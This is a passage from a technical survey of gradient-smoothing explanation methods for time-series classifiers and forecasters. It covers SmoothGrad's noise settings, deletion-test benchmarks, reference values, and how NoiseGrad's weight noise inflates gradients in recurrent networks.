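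Adjacent pixels are also similar, so images have a form of the same problem. But *SmoothGrad* bases its noise range of 10 to 20 percent on how maps of photographs look, and Ismail and colleagues point out that people cannot judge a map of a multivariate series by eye in the same way. *SAM* (2020) reports that changing the noise level from 0.2 to 0.1 or 0.3 greatly altered SmoothGrad maps of ordinary image classifiers.

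Noise can also move an attribution. In *Explanation of Dynamic Physical Field Predictions using WassersteinGrad*, Essafouri, Raynaud and colleagues (2026) studied a weather model that predicts maps of the atmosphere and takes each prediction as its next input. In one example, independent noise on the input map changed the forecast by only about 1 percent but visibly shifted the areas of high attribution. They trace such shifts to max-pooling and attention layers. In max-pooling, only the largest value in a patch receives the gradient, and noise can change which value is largest. Attention layers can switch their weight to other locations. If a narrow peak lands on five positions equally often across the noisy copies, averaging turns it into a plateau one fifth as high.

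To avoid the plateau, WassersteinGrad finds the map that requires the least total movement of attribution to reach all the noisy maps. It first takes absolute values and scales every map to the same total, which discards the sign and size of the influence. The signed average is still the exact gradient of the blurred model, so the plateau is not simply an error. The weather maps vary in space, but many time-series models also apply pooling and attention along the time axis, so a peak at 24 hours before the forecast could shift to 25 in the same way.

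### Outliers

SmoothGrad sets the noise level as a percentage of the range between the input's largest and smallest values. The image format limits this range, but a time series can contain a faulty sensor reading of any size. If the values run from −1 to 1 except for one spike of 50, the range is 51 and the 15 percent setting gives a noise level of 7.65, compared with 0.3 without the spike. The higher level is more than seven times the largest ordinary value, so the noise hides the ordinary values.

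Measuring the range from the 1st to the 99th percentile would keep the noise level near 0.3, as long as spikes make up well under 1 percent of the readings. The standard deviation is less safe, because a single spike of 50 in a sine wave of 1,000 steps raises it from 0.71 to 1.73. *BayesGrad* (2018), a paper on explaining graph networks, replaced the range rule with a fixed noise level because this was more stable.

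The two remedies for out-of-range pixels, clipping and *AdaptGrad*, do not carry over, because electricity prices and many other quantities have no fixed limits.

The range rule also makes explanations inconsistent over time, because models usually process a series in overlapping windows. The noise level jumps from 0.3 to 7.65 when the spike enters the window and falls back when the spike leaves, although the other readings are the same. Attributions from overlapping windows can disagree even without SmoothGrad. In *On the Consistency and Robustness of Saliency Explanations for Time Series Classification*, Balestra, Li and Müller (2023) placed the same series at three positions in a longer, padded input and found that the importance rankings of its time steps often had little in common, especially for transformers.

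### Channels with different units

Suppose a weather model receives air pressure between 98,000 and 104,000 pascals and temperature between −10 and 35 degrees Celsius. A single range for the whole input is about 104,000, so noise set at 15 percent of it is about 15,600, which is larger than the full range of either channel. Using a separate range for each channel gives noise of 900 pascals and 6.75 degrees.

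Standardizing every channel to mean 0 and standard deviation 1 has a similar effect, because one noise level then represents the same share of each channel's normal variation. Mercier, Bhatt and colleagues (2022) standardized their data this way in *Time to Focus* for a benchmark of other attribution methods. Standardization also makes gradients comparable across channels. In raw units, switching pressure from pascals to hectopascals would multiply its gradient by 100 without changing the model's behaviour.

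Some channels should get no noise. A holiday flag is 0 or 1, and a value of 0.3 has no meaning. Many models represent the hour of the day by a sine and a cosine, which together mark a point on a circle. Adding independent noise to the two values moves the point off the circle, where it no longer represents an hour. Other channels can wrongly get no noise if the noise is scaled to each channel's range in the current window. A channel that is constant in that window, such as the output of an idle pump, gets no noise even if it varies at other times. Taking the range from the training data avoids this.

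Essafouri and colleagues add noise to only one of their model's 21 channels, such as high-altitude wind. This avoids mixing units, but the noisy wind may no longer be consistent with the unaltered pressure and temperature fields.

### Missing values and irregular sampling

The usual ways of handling missing data cause problems when noise is added to a series with gaps. Suppose the data preparation fills each gap with the last reading and adds a mask channel, with 1 for real readings and 0 for filled ones. Independent noise makes the filled values differ from the reading they copy, and noise on the mask gives it values other than 0 and 1. A consistent procedure would add noise only to the real readings and then fill the gaps again. If one reading fills the next three steps, its noise appears at all four steps, and its score is the sum of the derivatives at those steps.

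Uneven spacing changes how much harm the noise does. Suppose a model computes the rate of change between neighbouring readings, and the noise level is 0.4. The noise changes the rate by about 0.009 per minute when readings are an hour apart, but by 0.57 per minute, sixty times as much, when they are one minute apart. If the time stamps themselves are inputs, noise on them can reverse the order of two readings. Two of the seven synthetic processes in Ismail and colleagues' benchmark are unevenly sampled, so SmoothGrad has at least been run on such data.

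### Correlated noise

A natural remedy is noise that itself varies smoothly, so that neighbouring readings move up or down together. One could draw it from a Gaussian distribution in which the correlation between the noise at times $t$ and $u$ is

$$\rho(t,u) = e^{-(t-u)^2/(2\ell^2)}$$

The length $\ell$ sets how long the noise stays similar. The formula uses elapsed time, so it also works for irregularly sampled series. With $\ell = 10$ steps and the same noise level of 0.4, the difference between neighbouring noise values has a standard deviation of 0.04, compared with 0.57 for independent noise. In the surge example, only about 3 copies in 10,000 now cross the threshold, and the scores return to 1.00 and 0.00.

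Agarwal and colleagues define SmoothGrad to allow any distribution of nearby inputs, so the noise can be correlated. The signed average of the gradients is still the gradient of a blurred model. However, there seems to be no published test of SmoothGrad with correlated noise.

Smooth noise also removes less speckle. If the model's output ripples as $x_T - x_{T-1}$ changes, noise that changes this difference by only 0.04 may leave much of the ripple. In the extreme case, all readings get the same noise, and SmoothGrad averages only over shifts of the whole series up or down. The choice of $\ell$ is therefore a trade-off between keeping the noisy series realistic and smoothing the gradient.

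### Noise on frequency components

The Fourier transform writes a series as a sum of waves, and one could add the noise to these waves instead of to the readings. If the transform preserves the length of vectors, adding independent noise of equal size to every component is the same as adding independent noise of that size to every reading. The effect is different only if the noise differs between frequencies.

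One option is to scale the noise to the strength of each Fourier component. The noisy copies of the sine wave would then be sine waves of the same period with slightly different heights and positions. At a noise level of 0.4, neighbouring noise values would differ by only about 0.025. This noise is also correlated, and its correlations come from the series itself. *ODE guided Neural Data Augmentation Techniques for Time Series Data* (2019) perturbs Fourier components that hold less than 10 percent of a signal's energy, but its purpose is to train more robust classifiers.

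The nearest published relative of SmoothGrad is the Wavelet Attribution Method, which Kasmi, Brunetto and colleagues (2024), in *One Wave To Explain Them All*, tested on sounds, images and volumes. Wavelets are short waves that each cover a limited stretch of the signal. The method adds ordinary independent noise to the signal and averages the gradients with respect to the wavelet coefficients. Because the transform is linear, the signed result is only a re-expression of the ordinary SmoothGrad map:

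$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \nabla_z f = (\mathcal W^{-1})^{T}\;\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \nabla_x f$$

Here $\mathcal W$ is the wavelet transform, $x$ is the signal and $z$ is its coefficients. Any advantage must come from ranking wavelets instead of single readings. On an audio classifier, the wavelet version had a faithfulness score of 0.197, compared with 0.184 for ordinary SmoothGrad.

Other frequency-based methods use masks instead of noise. *FreqRISE* (2024) randomly removes frequency components and converts the rest back into a time series, while *Time is Not Enough* (2024) alters regions defined by both time and frequency. *FLEXtime* (2024) learns which frequency bands to keep, because removing single components can create artefacts in the signal.

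*Time series saliency maps* (Kechris, Dan and Atienza, 2025) instead extends Integrated Gradients to frequencies and to trend and season, and applies the trend and season version to a forecasting model. Each reading is the sum of a trend value, a seasonal value and a remainder, so the output has the same derivative with respect to all three, and a plain or smoothed gradient could not separate trend from season. Integrated Gradients can separate them because it multiplies the derivative by each component's difference from a reference value.

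### Which output to explain

A forecasting model has no class score for SmoothGrad to differentiate. *NVExplain* (2026) describes such a model as a function from $C$ channels and $L$ past steps to $C$ channels and $H$ future steps. With 7 channels, 336 past steps and 96 future steps, it has 2,352 inputs and 672 outputs, so about 1.6 million derivatives. Getting a single saliency map requires reducing the forecast to one number.

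Essafouri and colleagues choose one output channel, such as surface wind, and average it over a region such as Paris. One could average a time-series forecast over future steps in the same way, but opposite effects would cancel. If a higher reading raises this evening's forecast by 0.5 and lowers tomorrow morning's by 0.5, the gradient of their average with respect to that reading is zero. *ConceptTS* (2026) notes that the relevant evidence may change across the forecast horizon. In *TempShap*, Zhao, Chelnokova and colleagues (2026) argue that an explanation should show both when an input matters and how its influence changes with the horizon.

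Separate maps for each future step preserve differences between steps that a map for the average forecast would hide. With 30 noisy copies and 96 steps, one channel needs 2,880 backward passes, compared with 30 for the average forecast. Averaging the signed maps afterwards gives exactly the map for the average forecast.

The peak of the forecast is another possible target, for instance when a grid operator plans for maximum demand. Its gradient comes only from the future step with the highest value. If the peak falls at 6 p.m. in some noisy copies and at 7 p.m. in others, SmoothGrad averages the gradients of the two hours, weighted by how many copies peak at each hour.

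Zhao and colleagues explain the forecast error instead, which is possible only once the actual value $y$ is known. Their method uses Shapley values, which divide a total among contributors, rather than gradients. The gradient of the squared error is $2(f(x)-y)\nabla f(x)$, so a gradient method would give every input a score of zero if the forecast were perfectly accurate, however strongly the forecast depended on that input.

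### Choosing a reference value

An explanation of a number also depends on what one compares it with. Letzgus, Wagner and colleagues (2021), in *Toward Explainable AI for Regression Models*, point out that classifiers have a natural comparison, the decision boundary, while models that predict numbers have none. They propose that the user choose a reference value $\tilde y$ and explain the difference

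$$g(x) = f(x) - \tilde y$$

In one example, two people bid 1,100 and 900 at an auction, and the item sells for the higher bid. Relative to a price of zero, both bidders share the credit about equally. If the seller would not have sold for less than 1,000, only the higher bidder contributes to the gain of 100 relative to that price. In an experiment with a network that estimates age from photographs, nearly all of a 96-year-old's facial features counted as evidence of age relative to a reference of 10 years, but mainly the area around the eyes did relative to 80 years.

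Letzgus and colleagues object to turning the question into a classification, such as whether the price $P$ exceeds 1,000, because very different functions can have the same boundary. For example, $P$ and $P^2/1000$ both equal 1,000 when $P = 1{,}000$, but at $P = 1{,}100$ their slopes are 1 and 2.2.

For SmoothGrad with plain gradients, the reference value does not affect the map. Subtracting a constant does not change a derivative, so $\nabla g = \nabla f$, and the map for "why 1,200 and not 1,000?" is identical to the map for "why 1,200 and not zero?". The noise level cannot replace the reference value, because it only sets how far from the input the gradients are taken.

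Integrated Gradients adds up gradients between a reference input and the actual one. If it is the base method, the user needs a reference series for which the model's forecast equals the reference value $\tilde y$. For electricity demand, this series could be the same days of the previous week, and the model's forecast from them would be the reference value. Letzgus and colleagues warn that many inputs can give the same reference value and that the choice can bias the explanation. Averaging over several reference inputs reduces this bias but takes more computation.

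They also want the contributions to have the unit of the forecast and to add up to the difference being explained. *How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?* (2026) meets a similar requirement by replacing parts of the input with a neutral baseline and measuring how the sales forecast changes. Noise averaging upsets this sum. If SmoothGrad adds noise to the actual input and keeps the reference series $\tilde x$ fixed, the averaged contributions add up to

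$$f_s(x) - f(\tilde x)$$

where $f_s$ is the blurred model. In the surge example, independent noise raised the average forecast by 0.82, so the contributions would add up to 0.82 more than the difference the user asked about.

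## Gradient smoothing tested on time-series models

Nearly all published tests of SmoothGrad on time series use classifiers, not forecasting models. In these tests, SmoothGrad usually scores a little better than the plain gradient and worse than Integrated Gradients. The size of the differences, and sometimes their direction, depends on what replaces the input values deleted in the test.

### Series with known evidence

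Ismail and colleagues built series in which they know where the evidence is, much as Bykov and colleagues did by pasting digits onto photographs. Each series has 50 features (channels) at 50 time steps, or 2,500 cells. A random process fills every cell. In most of the datasets, they then add 1 to a block of informative cells for the positive class and subtract 1 for the negative class. Ten layouts and seven random processes give 70 datasets. In the Middle Box layout, the block covers more than 35 percent of the cells and stays in the centre, while in Moving Box its position differs between series. In the "rare" layouts, it covers less than 5 percent.

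Ismail and colleagues tested LSTMs, LSTMs with attention to earlier inputs, transformers, and temporal convolutional networks (TCNs), which apply convolutions along the time axis. They reported results only for networks with accuracy above 95 percent. They compared ten methods, including SmoothGrad, the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients, against a random ranking.

To score a map, they select the highest-scoring cells that together hold a given share of the map's total score. They replace these cells with new draws from the random process and record the network's accuracy. With $R$ for the scores, $H$ for the selected cells and $B$ for the informative block, the measures are

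$$\text{precision} = \frac{\sum_{H\cap B} R}{\sum_{H} R}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\sum_{H\cap B} R}{\sum_{B} R}$$

Precision is low if the map highlights uninformative cells, and recall is low if it misses informative ones. The share of cells selected rises from 0 to 100 percent in steps of 10, and the table gives the area under each curve for the TCN. For accuracy, a smaller area is better because it means the network's accuracy falls after fewer cells are replaced. Deep SHAP, a variant of SHAP, compares the network's internal activations with those for reference inputs.

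| Method | Middle Box: precision | Recall | Accuracy | Moving Box: precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.328 | 0.457 | 64.90 | 0.229 | 0.394 | 95.35 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.300 | 0.451 | 64.00 | 0.247 | 0.395 | 92.90 |
| Deep SHAP | 0.344 | 0.452 | 68.30 | 0.288 | 0.435 | 94.05 |
| Plain gradient, rescaled | 0.381 | 0.471 | 62.20 | 0.326 | 0.456 | 84.00 |

Smoothing lowered the plain gradient's precision on Middle Box and raised it slightly on Moving Box. Integrated Gradients appears only in the paper's graphs, which show no clear difference between the methods. A map unrelated to the block would have a precision of at least 0.35 on Middle Box, so the first three methods are roughly at chance there.

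Smoothing also has little chance to help on Middle Box. When the background is independent Gaussian noise, the best possible classifier adds up the cells in the block, with log-odds of $2\sum_B x$. The gradient of the log-odds is 2 inside the block and 0 outside it, with or without smoothing. In Moving Box, the best rule has to allow for different positions and is not a simple sum, so smoothing has more chance to help. The paper gives SmoothGrad's formula but not the noise level or the number of copies, so the small gain is hard to interpret.

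### Right time steps, wrong features

Most methods in the benchmark found the informative time steps but not the informative features within them. When one feature scored highly at a given step, nearly all the others did too, whatever their values. The architecture affected precision and recall more than the explanation method did. For the LSTM, replacing the top-ranked input cells did not clearly hurt accuracy more than replacing random ones. For the TCN, the plain gradient and SmoothGrad produced the steepest drop in accuracy on all datasets, but the methods with the steepest drops mostly had the lowest precision and recall.

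Ismail and colleagues then fed handwritten digits to the networks as time series. A TCN that read each digit as 784 steps of a single feature produced legible maps, as did an ordinary convolutional network that treated the digit as an image. When the TCN read 28 features at each of 28 steps, its maps mostly showed which steps mattered. Ismail and colleagues conclude that the methods fail when time and features are mixed, but they don't establish exactly why.

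Turbé, Bjelogrlic and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of post-hoc interpretability methods in time-series classification*, object that a network need not use all the informative cells and may use others. Middle Box with Gaussian noise supports this objection, because the sum of only 16 informative cells averages +16 or −16 with a standard deviation of 4, which separates the classes almost perfectly. A faithful explanation of a network that used only those 16 cells would have very low recall, because the block contains more than 875. They also criticise the benchmark because its classes differ in average level, a static property, whereas real tasks often depend on how values follow one another. Their own synthetic data require the network to learn such a dependence across at least two features.

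### Temporal saliency rescaling

Temporal saliency rescaling, which produced the best scores in the table, separates the importance of a time step from the importance of a feature. Ismail and colleagues designed it to work with any base method:

1. Compute the base method's map for the original series.
2. Set all features at one time step to zero, compute the map again, and add up the absolute changes over all cells. This is the step's time score. Repeat for every step.
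3. At each step whose time score exceeds a threshold, set one feature at a time to zero and add up the changes in the same way. This gives the feature score.
4. Multiply the time score by the feature score.

(The printed formula for the third operation blanks the feature at all time steps, but the description beside it and the stated cost fit a single cell.)

A 50-by-50 series needs about 2,550 maps if every time step passes the threshold and about 300 if a tenth do. A faster variant, which blanks whole time steps and whole features separately, needs about 100. Using SmoothGrad as the base method multiplies the computation by the number of noisy copies.

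The final score measures how much the map changes when an input value is removed, not how high the map's entries are. If the output is a weighted sum of the inputs, its gradient is constant, so rescaling gives every cell a score of zero no matter how much the output depends on it.

Rescaling improved the maps of most methods but not those of SmoothGrad or Gradient SHAP, a related method that also uses random noise. Ismail and colleagues judged this by eye and gave no scores for rescaled SmoothGrad. They suspect that a noisy gradient is a poor starting point for rescaling. One possible reason is that SmoothGrad draws new noise for every map, so two maps differ even if blanking a value has no effect.

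If the sampling error of each cell has a standard deviation of $\tau$, two maps of the same series differ by about $1.13\tau$ per cell, or $2{,}800\tau$ over 2,500 cells. If blanking an important time step truly changes 50 cells by $10\tau$ each, its time score is only about 16 percent higher than that of an irrelevant step. Without sampling error, the scores would be $500\tau$ and zero. Reusing the same noise for every map would remove most of this problem. Sampling error may not be the whole explanation, however, because Shapley value sampling is also random and did improve with rescaling.

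### Classifiers of real series

*Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions* (Baer, Grau and colleagues, 2025) contains the broadest comparison of SmoothGrad and the plain gradient on real series. Baer and colleagues used four datasets from the UCR archive, a standard collection of labelled series. FordA, FordB and Wafer have two classes each, and ElectricDevices has seven. The classifiers were a ResNet and InceptionTime, a network designed for time series. They used five methods to explain the predicted class for 300 test series per class.

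They then replaced time steps in order of importance, 2 percent of the series at a time and up to half of it, and recorded the probability of the predicted class. One run started with the most relevant steps and another with the least relevant. The degradation score is the average gap between the two runs:

$$DS = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\big(p_i^{\text{least}} - p_i^{\text{most}}\big)$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability after the $i$-th of $m$ replacements. The score is positive if the top-ranked steps matter more to the prediction, zero if the order makes no difference, and negative if the bottom-ranked steps matter more.

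Baer and colleagues tried six kinds of replacement: zeros, Gaussian noise, uniform noise, values with the sign flipped, values inverted around the maximum, and the average of the preceding stretch. The table gives the InceptionTime scores for zeros and then for Gaussian noise.

| Method | FordA | FordB | Wafer | ElectricDevices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | −0.096 / −0.004 | −0.072 / −0.029 | 0.024 / 0.016 | 0.085 / 0.029 |
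| SmoothGrad | 0.051 / 0.012 | −0.069 / 0.014 | 0.044 / 0.119 | 0.076 / 0.079 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.173 / 0.109 | 0.091 / 0.130 | 0.079 / −0.098 | 0.187 / −0.001 |
| Gradient SHAP | 0.149 / −0.025 | 0.081 / −0.025 | 0.050 / 0.177 | 0.164 / 0.050 |
| Occlusion | 0.205 / 0.141 | 0.103 / 0.182 | 0.278 / −0.204 | 0.269 / −0.036 |

Across both classifiers, all four datasets and all six replacements, SmoothGrad beat the plain gradient in 41 of 48 comparisons, tied in 3 and lost in 4. Integrated Gradients beat SmoothGrad in 40 of the 48. SmoothGrad's highest score was 0.220. These comparisons are not independent, since the six replacements test the same explanations, and many of the differences are tiny.

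### Noise or multiplication

Integrated Gradients may outperform SmoothGrad largely because it multiplies by the difference between the input and a reference, usually zero, rather than because of how it averages. The test measures the effect of replacing a time step's value $x$ with $r$, which changes the output by about $g\,(r-x)$, where $g$ is the gradient for that time step. Replacing a value that is already zero with zero therefore changes nothing, however large the gradient. Because Integrated Gradients includes a similar difference, it partly predicts the effect that the test measures. SmoothGrad and the plain gradient lack this factor, so a fairer comparison would include SmoothGrad multiplied by the input.

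The benchmark by Mercier and colleagues suggests that this multiplication matters a lot. It did not include SmoothGrad, but it did include Gradient SHAP, which adds Gaussian noise to the input, takes gradients at random points between a reference and the noisy input, and multiplies them by the difference between the two. Mercier and colleagues started with an all-zero series and restored the original values, most important first. The table shows the percentage of values they had to restore before the classifier's prediction matched its original one on 90 of 100 test series (lower is better).

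| Method | ECG5000 | FaceDetection | CharacterTrajectories | FordA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 32 | 48 | 34 | 88 |
| Gradient times input | 18 | 26 | 16 | 69 |
| Gradient SHAP | 15 | 60 | 15 | 69 |

On ECG5000, a set of heartbeat recordings, multiplying the plain gradient by the input reduced the share from 32 to 18 percent. Gradient SHAP reduced it by only 3 points more, and that difference may come from its reference points instead of its noise. Complete agreement on the same heartbeats required 75 percent of the values for both Gradient SHAP and the plain gradient, but 42 percent for gradient times input. Gradient SHAP did much worse than both on FaceDetection, but the classifier there was poor, with an F1 score of 0.60 on a two-class task.

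Some other comparisons also cover Gradient SHAP but not SmoothGrad. Turbé and colleagues tested six methods on electrocardiograms, FordA and their synthetic data. *TimeSliver* (2026) introduces a classifier with built-in explanations and compares it with twelve methods on seven datasets.

### Replacement values and classes

Most networks require a value at every time step, so a deletion test has to replace readings rather than remove them, and the replacement values can themselves affect the prediction. After standardization, zero is the average of the series, so a run of zeros is a flat line. If a classifier has learned that flat stretches are typical of one class, inserting zeros into a series of that class can strengthen the prediction, even when the explanation identified the right time steps.

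Baer and colleagues call such differences class-dependent perturbation effects. To account for them, they subtract a penalty from the average degradation score. For two classes, at the full penalty they used, the adjusted score is

$$DS_c = \overline{DS} - \tfrac12\,\big|\overline{DS}_1-\overline{DS}_0\big|$$

When both classes have the same number of series, this is the score of the worse class. The better class's score can then be calculated from the published figures as $2\,\overline{DS}-DS_c$. The table shows this calculation for FordA, with InceptionTime as the model and zeros as the replacement values.

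| Method | Average | Worse class | Better class (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | −0.096 | −0.197 | 0.005 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.051 | 0.001 | 0.101 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.173 | 0.000 | 0.346 |
| Occlusion | 0.205 | −0.001 | 0.411 |

For every method, one class has a score of almost zero, so the ranking of the methods depends only on the other class. Baer and colleagues saw the same pattern when they plotted the two classes of FordB separately. None of the replacements had much effect on class 0, while the scores for class 1 varied widely.

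The mix of classes therefore affects the result. If 90 percent of the FordA series came from one class, occlusion would score about 0.37 or 0.04, depending on which class, with the same explanations. In Wafer's test set, 89 percent of the series do belong to one class. Baer and colleagues avoided this imbalance by sampling equally from each class.

Changing the replacement value can also reverse a result. For SmoothGrad on FordB with InceptionTime, the worse class scores −0.134 when values are replaced with zeros, −0.021 with a constant of 0.5, and 0.009 with a constant of 1. On Wafer, occlusion ranks best of the five methods with zeros and worst with Gaussian noise. Occlusion computes its scores by replacing values, so a test that uses a similar replacement probably favours it.

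Baer and colleagues recommend reporting each class separately and using several replacements. *Revisiting the robustness of post-hoc interpretability methods* (2024) adds the spread of the results across series, which an average hides, and *Don't Get Me Wrong* (2022) uses six quality measures. Turbé and colleagues instead corrupt random portions of the training series in the same way as the test does, so the network has already been trained on such series when it is tested. Unlike remove and retrain, this doesn't need a new network for each explanation method. But it evaluates explanations of a specially trained network, so the results may not hold for a model trained in the usual way.

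### When deletion and known evidence disagree

A second study, *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?* (Baer, Grau and colleagues, 2025), tested whether deletion scores identify the maps that highlight the evidence. Each series was 150 steps of Gaussian noise with a level shift, pulse, sine wave or rising trend added at a random position. The two classes differed only in the pattern's height (1 or 2) or its length (30 or 60 steps), which gave eight datasets. The study used the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and occlusion, but not SmoothGrad.

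The explanations located the pattern better for the class with the higher or longer pattern in seven of the eight datasets, but their degradation scores were better for the other class in six of the eight. For example, the plain gradient on a ResNet located a sine wave better when it was high than when it was low (0.357 against 0.219, where 0 is chance). With zeros as the replacement, its degradation scores were 0.043 for the high wave and 0.511 for the low one. The rank correlation between the two measures within the datasets and classes ranged only from −0.18 to 0.29.

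This disagreement makes SmoothGrad's small lead over the plain gradient in the deletion tests weak evidence that its maps better locate the relevant part of a series. It does not show that deletion scores are wrong, as Baer and colleagues acknowledge. A network may detect a level shift from its edges alone, in which case a faithful map would cover only part of the pattern.

### The same series in another position

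Balestra and colleagues moved a series to different positions in a padded input and used feature permutation, feature ablation and Integrated Gradients, but not SmoothGrad. They measured how well the rankings of the cells agreed using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The table gives the average tau for Integrated Gradients on three of the study's five datasets.

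| Network | Power Demand | Wine | Italy Power Demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.852 | 0.918 | 0.767 |
| TCN | 0.060 | 0.052 | 0.192 |
| Transformer | 0.026 | 0.107 | 0.204 |

The LSTM's explanations are far more consistent, but they are not necessarily more faithful. If the scores simply rise towards the end of the input, the ranking stays the same wherever the series is positioned. Balestra and colleagues observed that the latest time steps tended to matter most, and in the synthetic benchmark the LSTM's explanations were hard to distinguish from random ones.

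SmoothGrad's built-in stability would not necessarily help here, because moving a whole series can change many values by a large amount.

Balestra and colleagues also swapped pairs of channels and expected each channel's scores to move with it. All three methods partly failed the study's tests of consistency and robustness. But a network that has learned to treat temperature and pressure differently should respond to such a swap, so a changed map is not always an error.

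### Forecasting models

Tests of SmoothGrad on time-series forecasting models are hard to find, apart from work on weather maps. So are tests on time-series foundation models, which are large models trained on many different series. The classification results cannot show whether smoothing helps by removing ripple or by reaching the decision boundary, because a classifier has both.

Some of the tools for testing gradient smoothing on time-series models already exist. *Evaluation of Local Explanation Methods for Multivariate Time Series Forecasting* (2020) proposes two measures for evaluating explanations of any forecasting model and discusses LIME and SHAP as explanation methods. *Gradient-based Explanations for Deep Learning Survival Models* (2025) adapts SmoothGrad to survival models, which predict, for example, a patient's chance of being alive at each future time. The adapted method explains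 the prediction for each time $t$ separately, which shows how a feature's influence changes over time. The paper classes the result as a measure of sensitivity rather than a true attribution.

A deletion test on a forecasting model would have to measure the change in the predicted number, and the result would still depend on the replacement value. If a model predicts that the next value will equal the last one, replacing a last reading of 2 with zero changes the forecast by 2, while replacing a last reading of 0.1 with zero changes it by 0.1. The gradient is 1 in both cases, with or without SmoothGrad.

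## Weight noise in recurrent networks and transformers

NoiseGrad multiplies every weight by its own random factor with mean 1. The effect on an explanation depends on how often the network applies the same weight between an input value and the output. A feedforward image classifier applies it once, while a recurrent network applies it again at every time step. Researchers have hardly tested NoiseGrad on text or time series, so most of this section is derivation, supported by experiments that added noise to weights for other purposes.

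### One use of each weight

In a feedforward ReLU network, the gradient of a logit (the raw score of a class, before it becomes a probability) is a sum over paths. Each path runs from the input value $x_i$ to the logit $z$ through one weight per layer:

$$\frac{\partial z}{\partial x_i} = \sum_{p} a_p\; w_{p,1}\,w_{p,2}\cdots w_{p,L}$$

Here $a_p$ is 1 if every unit on path $p$ is on, and 0 otherwise. No path uses a weight twice. This is also true of convolutional networks, which apply the same weights at many positions but have different weights in each layer. If the on-off pattern stays fixed, the noise factors on a path are independent of each other, and

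$$\mathbb E\big[\eta_1 w_{p,1}\cdots \eta_L w_{p,L}\big] = w_{p,1}\cdots w_{p,L}$$

Apart from sampling error, NoiseGrad's average gradient over many noisy networks can differ from the plain gradient only if the noise switches some units on or off. The same holds for a forecasting model that outputs a number. If the forecast is linear, NoiseGrad has no effect.

The argument holds only when gradients are averaged with their signs. Suppose an input value affects the output through two paths of strength 1 and −1, each with one noisy weight. Its gradient without noise is zero, but at a noise level of 0.2 the average magnitude of the noisy gradients is about 0.23. The argument also doesn't apply to probabilities, because the step from logits to probabilities is not linear in the weights.

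In the earlier forecasting model, which adds a surge after a jump of more than 0.2, weight noise can change the pattern and so alter the explanation. Noise of 0.2 on the two weights that compute the jump turns $x_T - x_{T-1}$ into $\eta_1 x_T - \eta_2 x_{T-1}$. At the crest of a sine wave, where both readings are about 1, the noisy jump has a standard deviation of 0.28 and exceeds the threshold in 24 percent of the noisy networks. NoiseGrad then gives the two readings scores of about 2.4 and −1.0, compared with 1 and 0 for the plain gradient. At the steepest point of the wave, where SmoothGrad distorted the explanation, both readings are close to zero and weight noise has almost no effect.

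Weight noise therefore distorts the differences a model computes between readings most when the level of the series is high. In a model that receives temperatures in degrees Celsius, the computed difference between two readings of 20 would be random, with a standard deviation of 5.7 degrees. Standardizing the series reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

### Reused weights in recurrent networks

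Take the simplest recurrent network, which keeps one number $h$ in memory and updates it at each step:

$$h_t = w\,h_{t-1} + x_t$$

An input from $k$ steps ago reaches the current state through $k$ multiplications by the same $w$, so its gradient is $w^k$. NoiseGrad draws one factor $\eta$ for this weight and uses it at every step. The average gradient becomes

$$\mathbb E\big[(\eta w)^k\big] = w^k\,\mathbb E[\eta^k], \qquad \mathbb E[\eta^k] \approx 1 + \frac{k(k-1)}{2}\,\sigma_{NG}^2 \;\text{ for small noise}$$

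At $\sigma_{NG} = 0.2$ and ten steps, $\mathbb E[\eta^{10}]$ is about 4.0. The table shows the effect on a network with $w = 0.9$.

| Steps back | Plain gradient | Inflation | Average noisy gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 0.59 | 1.42 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 4.02 | 1.40 |
| 20 | 0.12 | 127 | 15.5 |

Older inputs matter less in the actual network, but the input from 20 steps ago appears to matter most in the averaged explanation. This happens because the weight exceeds 1 in 29 percent of the noisy networks, which makes their memory grow with time instead of fading.

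A few extreme draws produce most of the inflation. A factor of 1.4, two standard deviations above the mean, becomes 29 after ten steps. The standard deviation of $\eta^{10}$ is 10.5, so an average over 25 noisy networks still has a standard error of 2.1. To keep the inflation below 5 percent, the noise level would have to be at most about 0.033 for ten steps and about 0.003 for 100 steps.

This one-unit network is close to the worst case. A layer of 650 units has 422,500 recurrent connections, each with its own noise, and a ten-step path seldom uses the same one twice. The inflation is serious where units feed mainly into themselves. An LSTM limits it differently, by multiplying its memory at each step by a forget gate, a number between 0 and 1. With a gate of 0.95, 7.7 percent of the memory survives 50 steps. If the input to the gate rises or falls by 20 percent, the surviving share becomes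 23.7 or 1.1 percent. The average of these is 12.4 percent, 1.6 times the original share. This inflation is bounded because no gate can exceed 1.

Some feedforward models have the same problem. A forecasting model that predicts one hour ahead and uses each prediction as its next input applies all its weights 24 times to forecast a day.

### Fresh noise or shared noise

Drawing a new factor for each time step would make the path argument valid again, because the ten factors on a path would be independent. The average gradient would stay at $w^{10}$, with a relative standard deviation of only 0.69. But the perturbed model would no longer be a recurrent network, which by definition applies the same weights at every step. The Bayesian motivation for NoiseGrad requires averaging over a set of alternative networks, and this average would not meet that requirement.

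The same choice arose in research on dropout, a training method that randomly switches off units. Early researchers found that dropout worked badly on recurrent connections. *Recurrent Neural Network Regularization* (2014) reports Bayer and colleagues' explanation that recurrence amplifies the noise, and applies dropout only to the other connections. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *A Theoretically Grounded Application of Dropout in Recurrent Neural Networks*, instead treated the weights as random variables. Each draw of the weights then defines one network, so the same dropout mask must apply at every time step, including to the recurrent connections. They note that the more common view of dropout, as an ensemble of networks, does not settle whether to share the mask across time steps.

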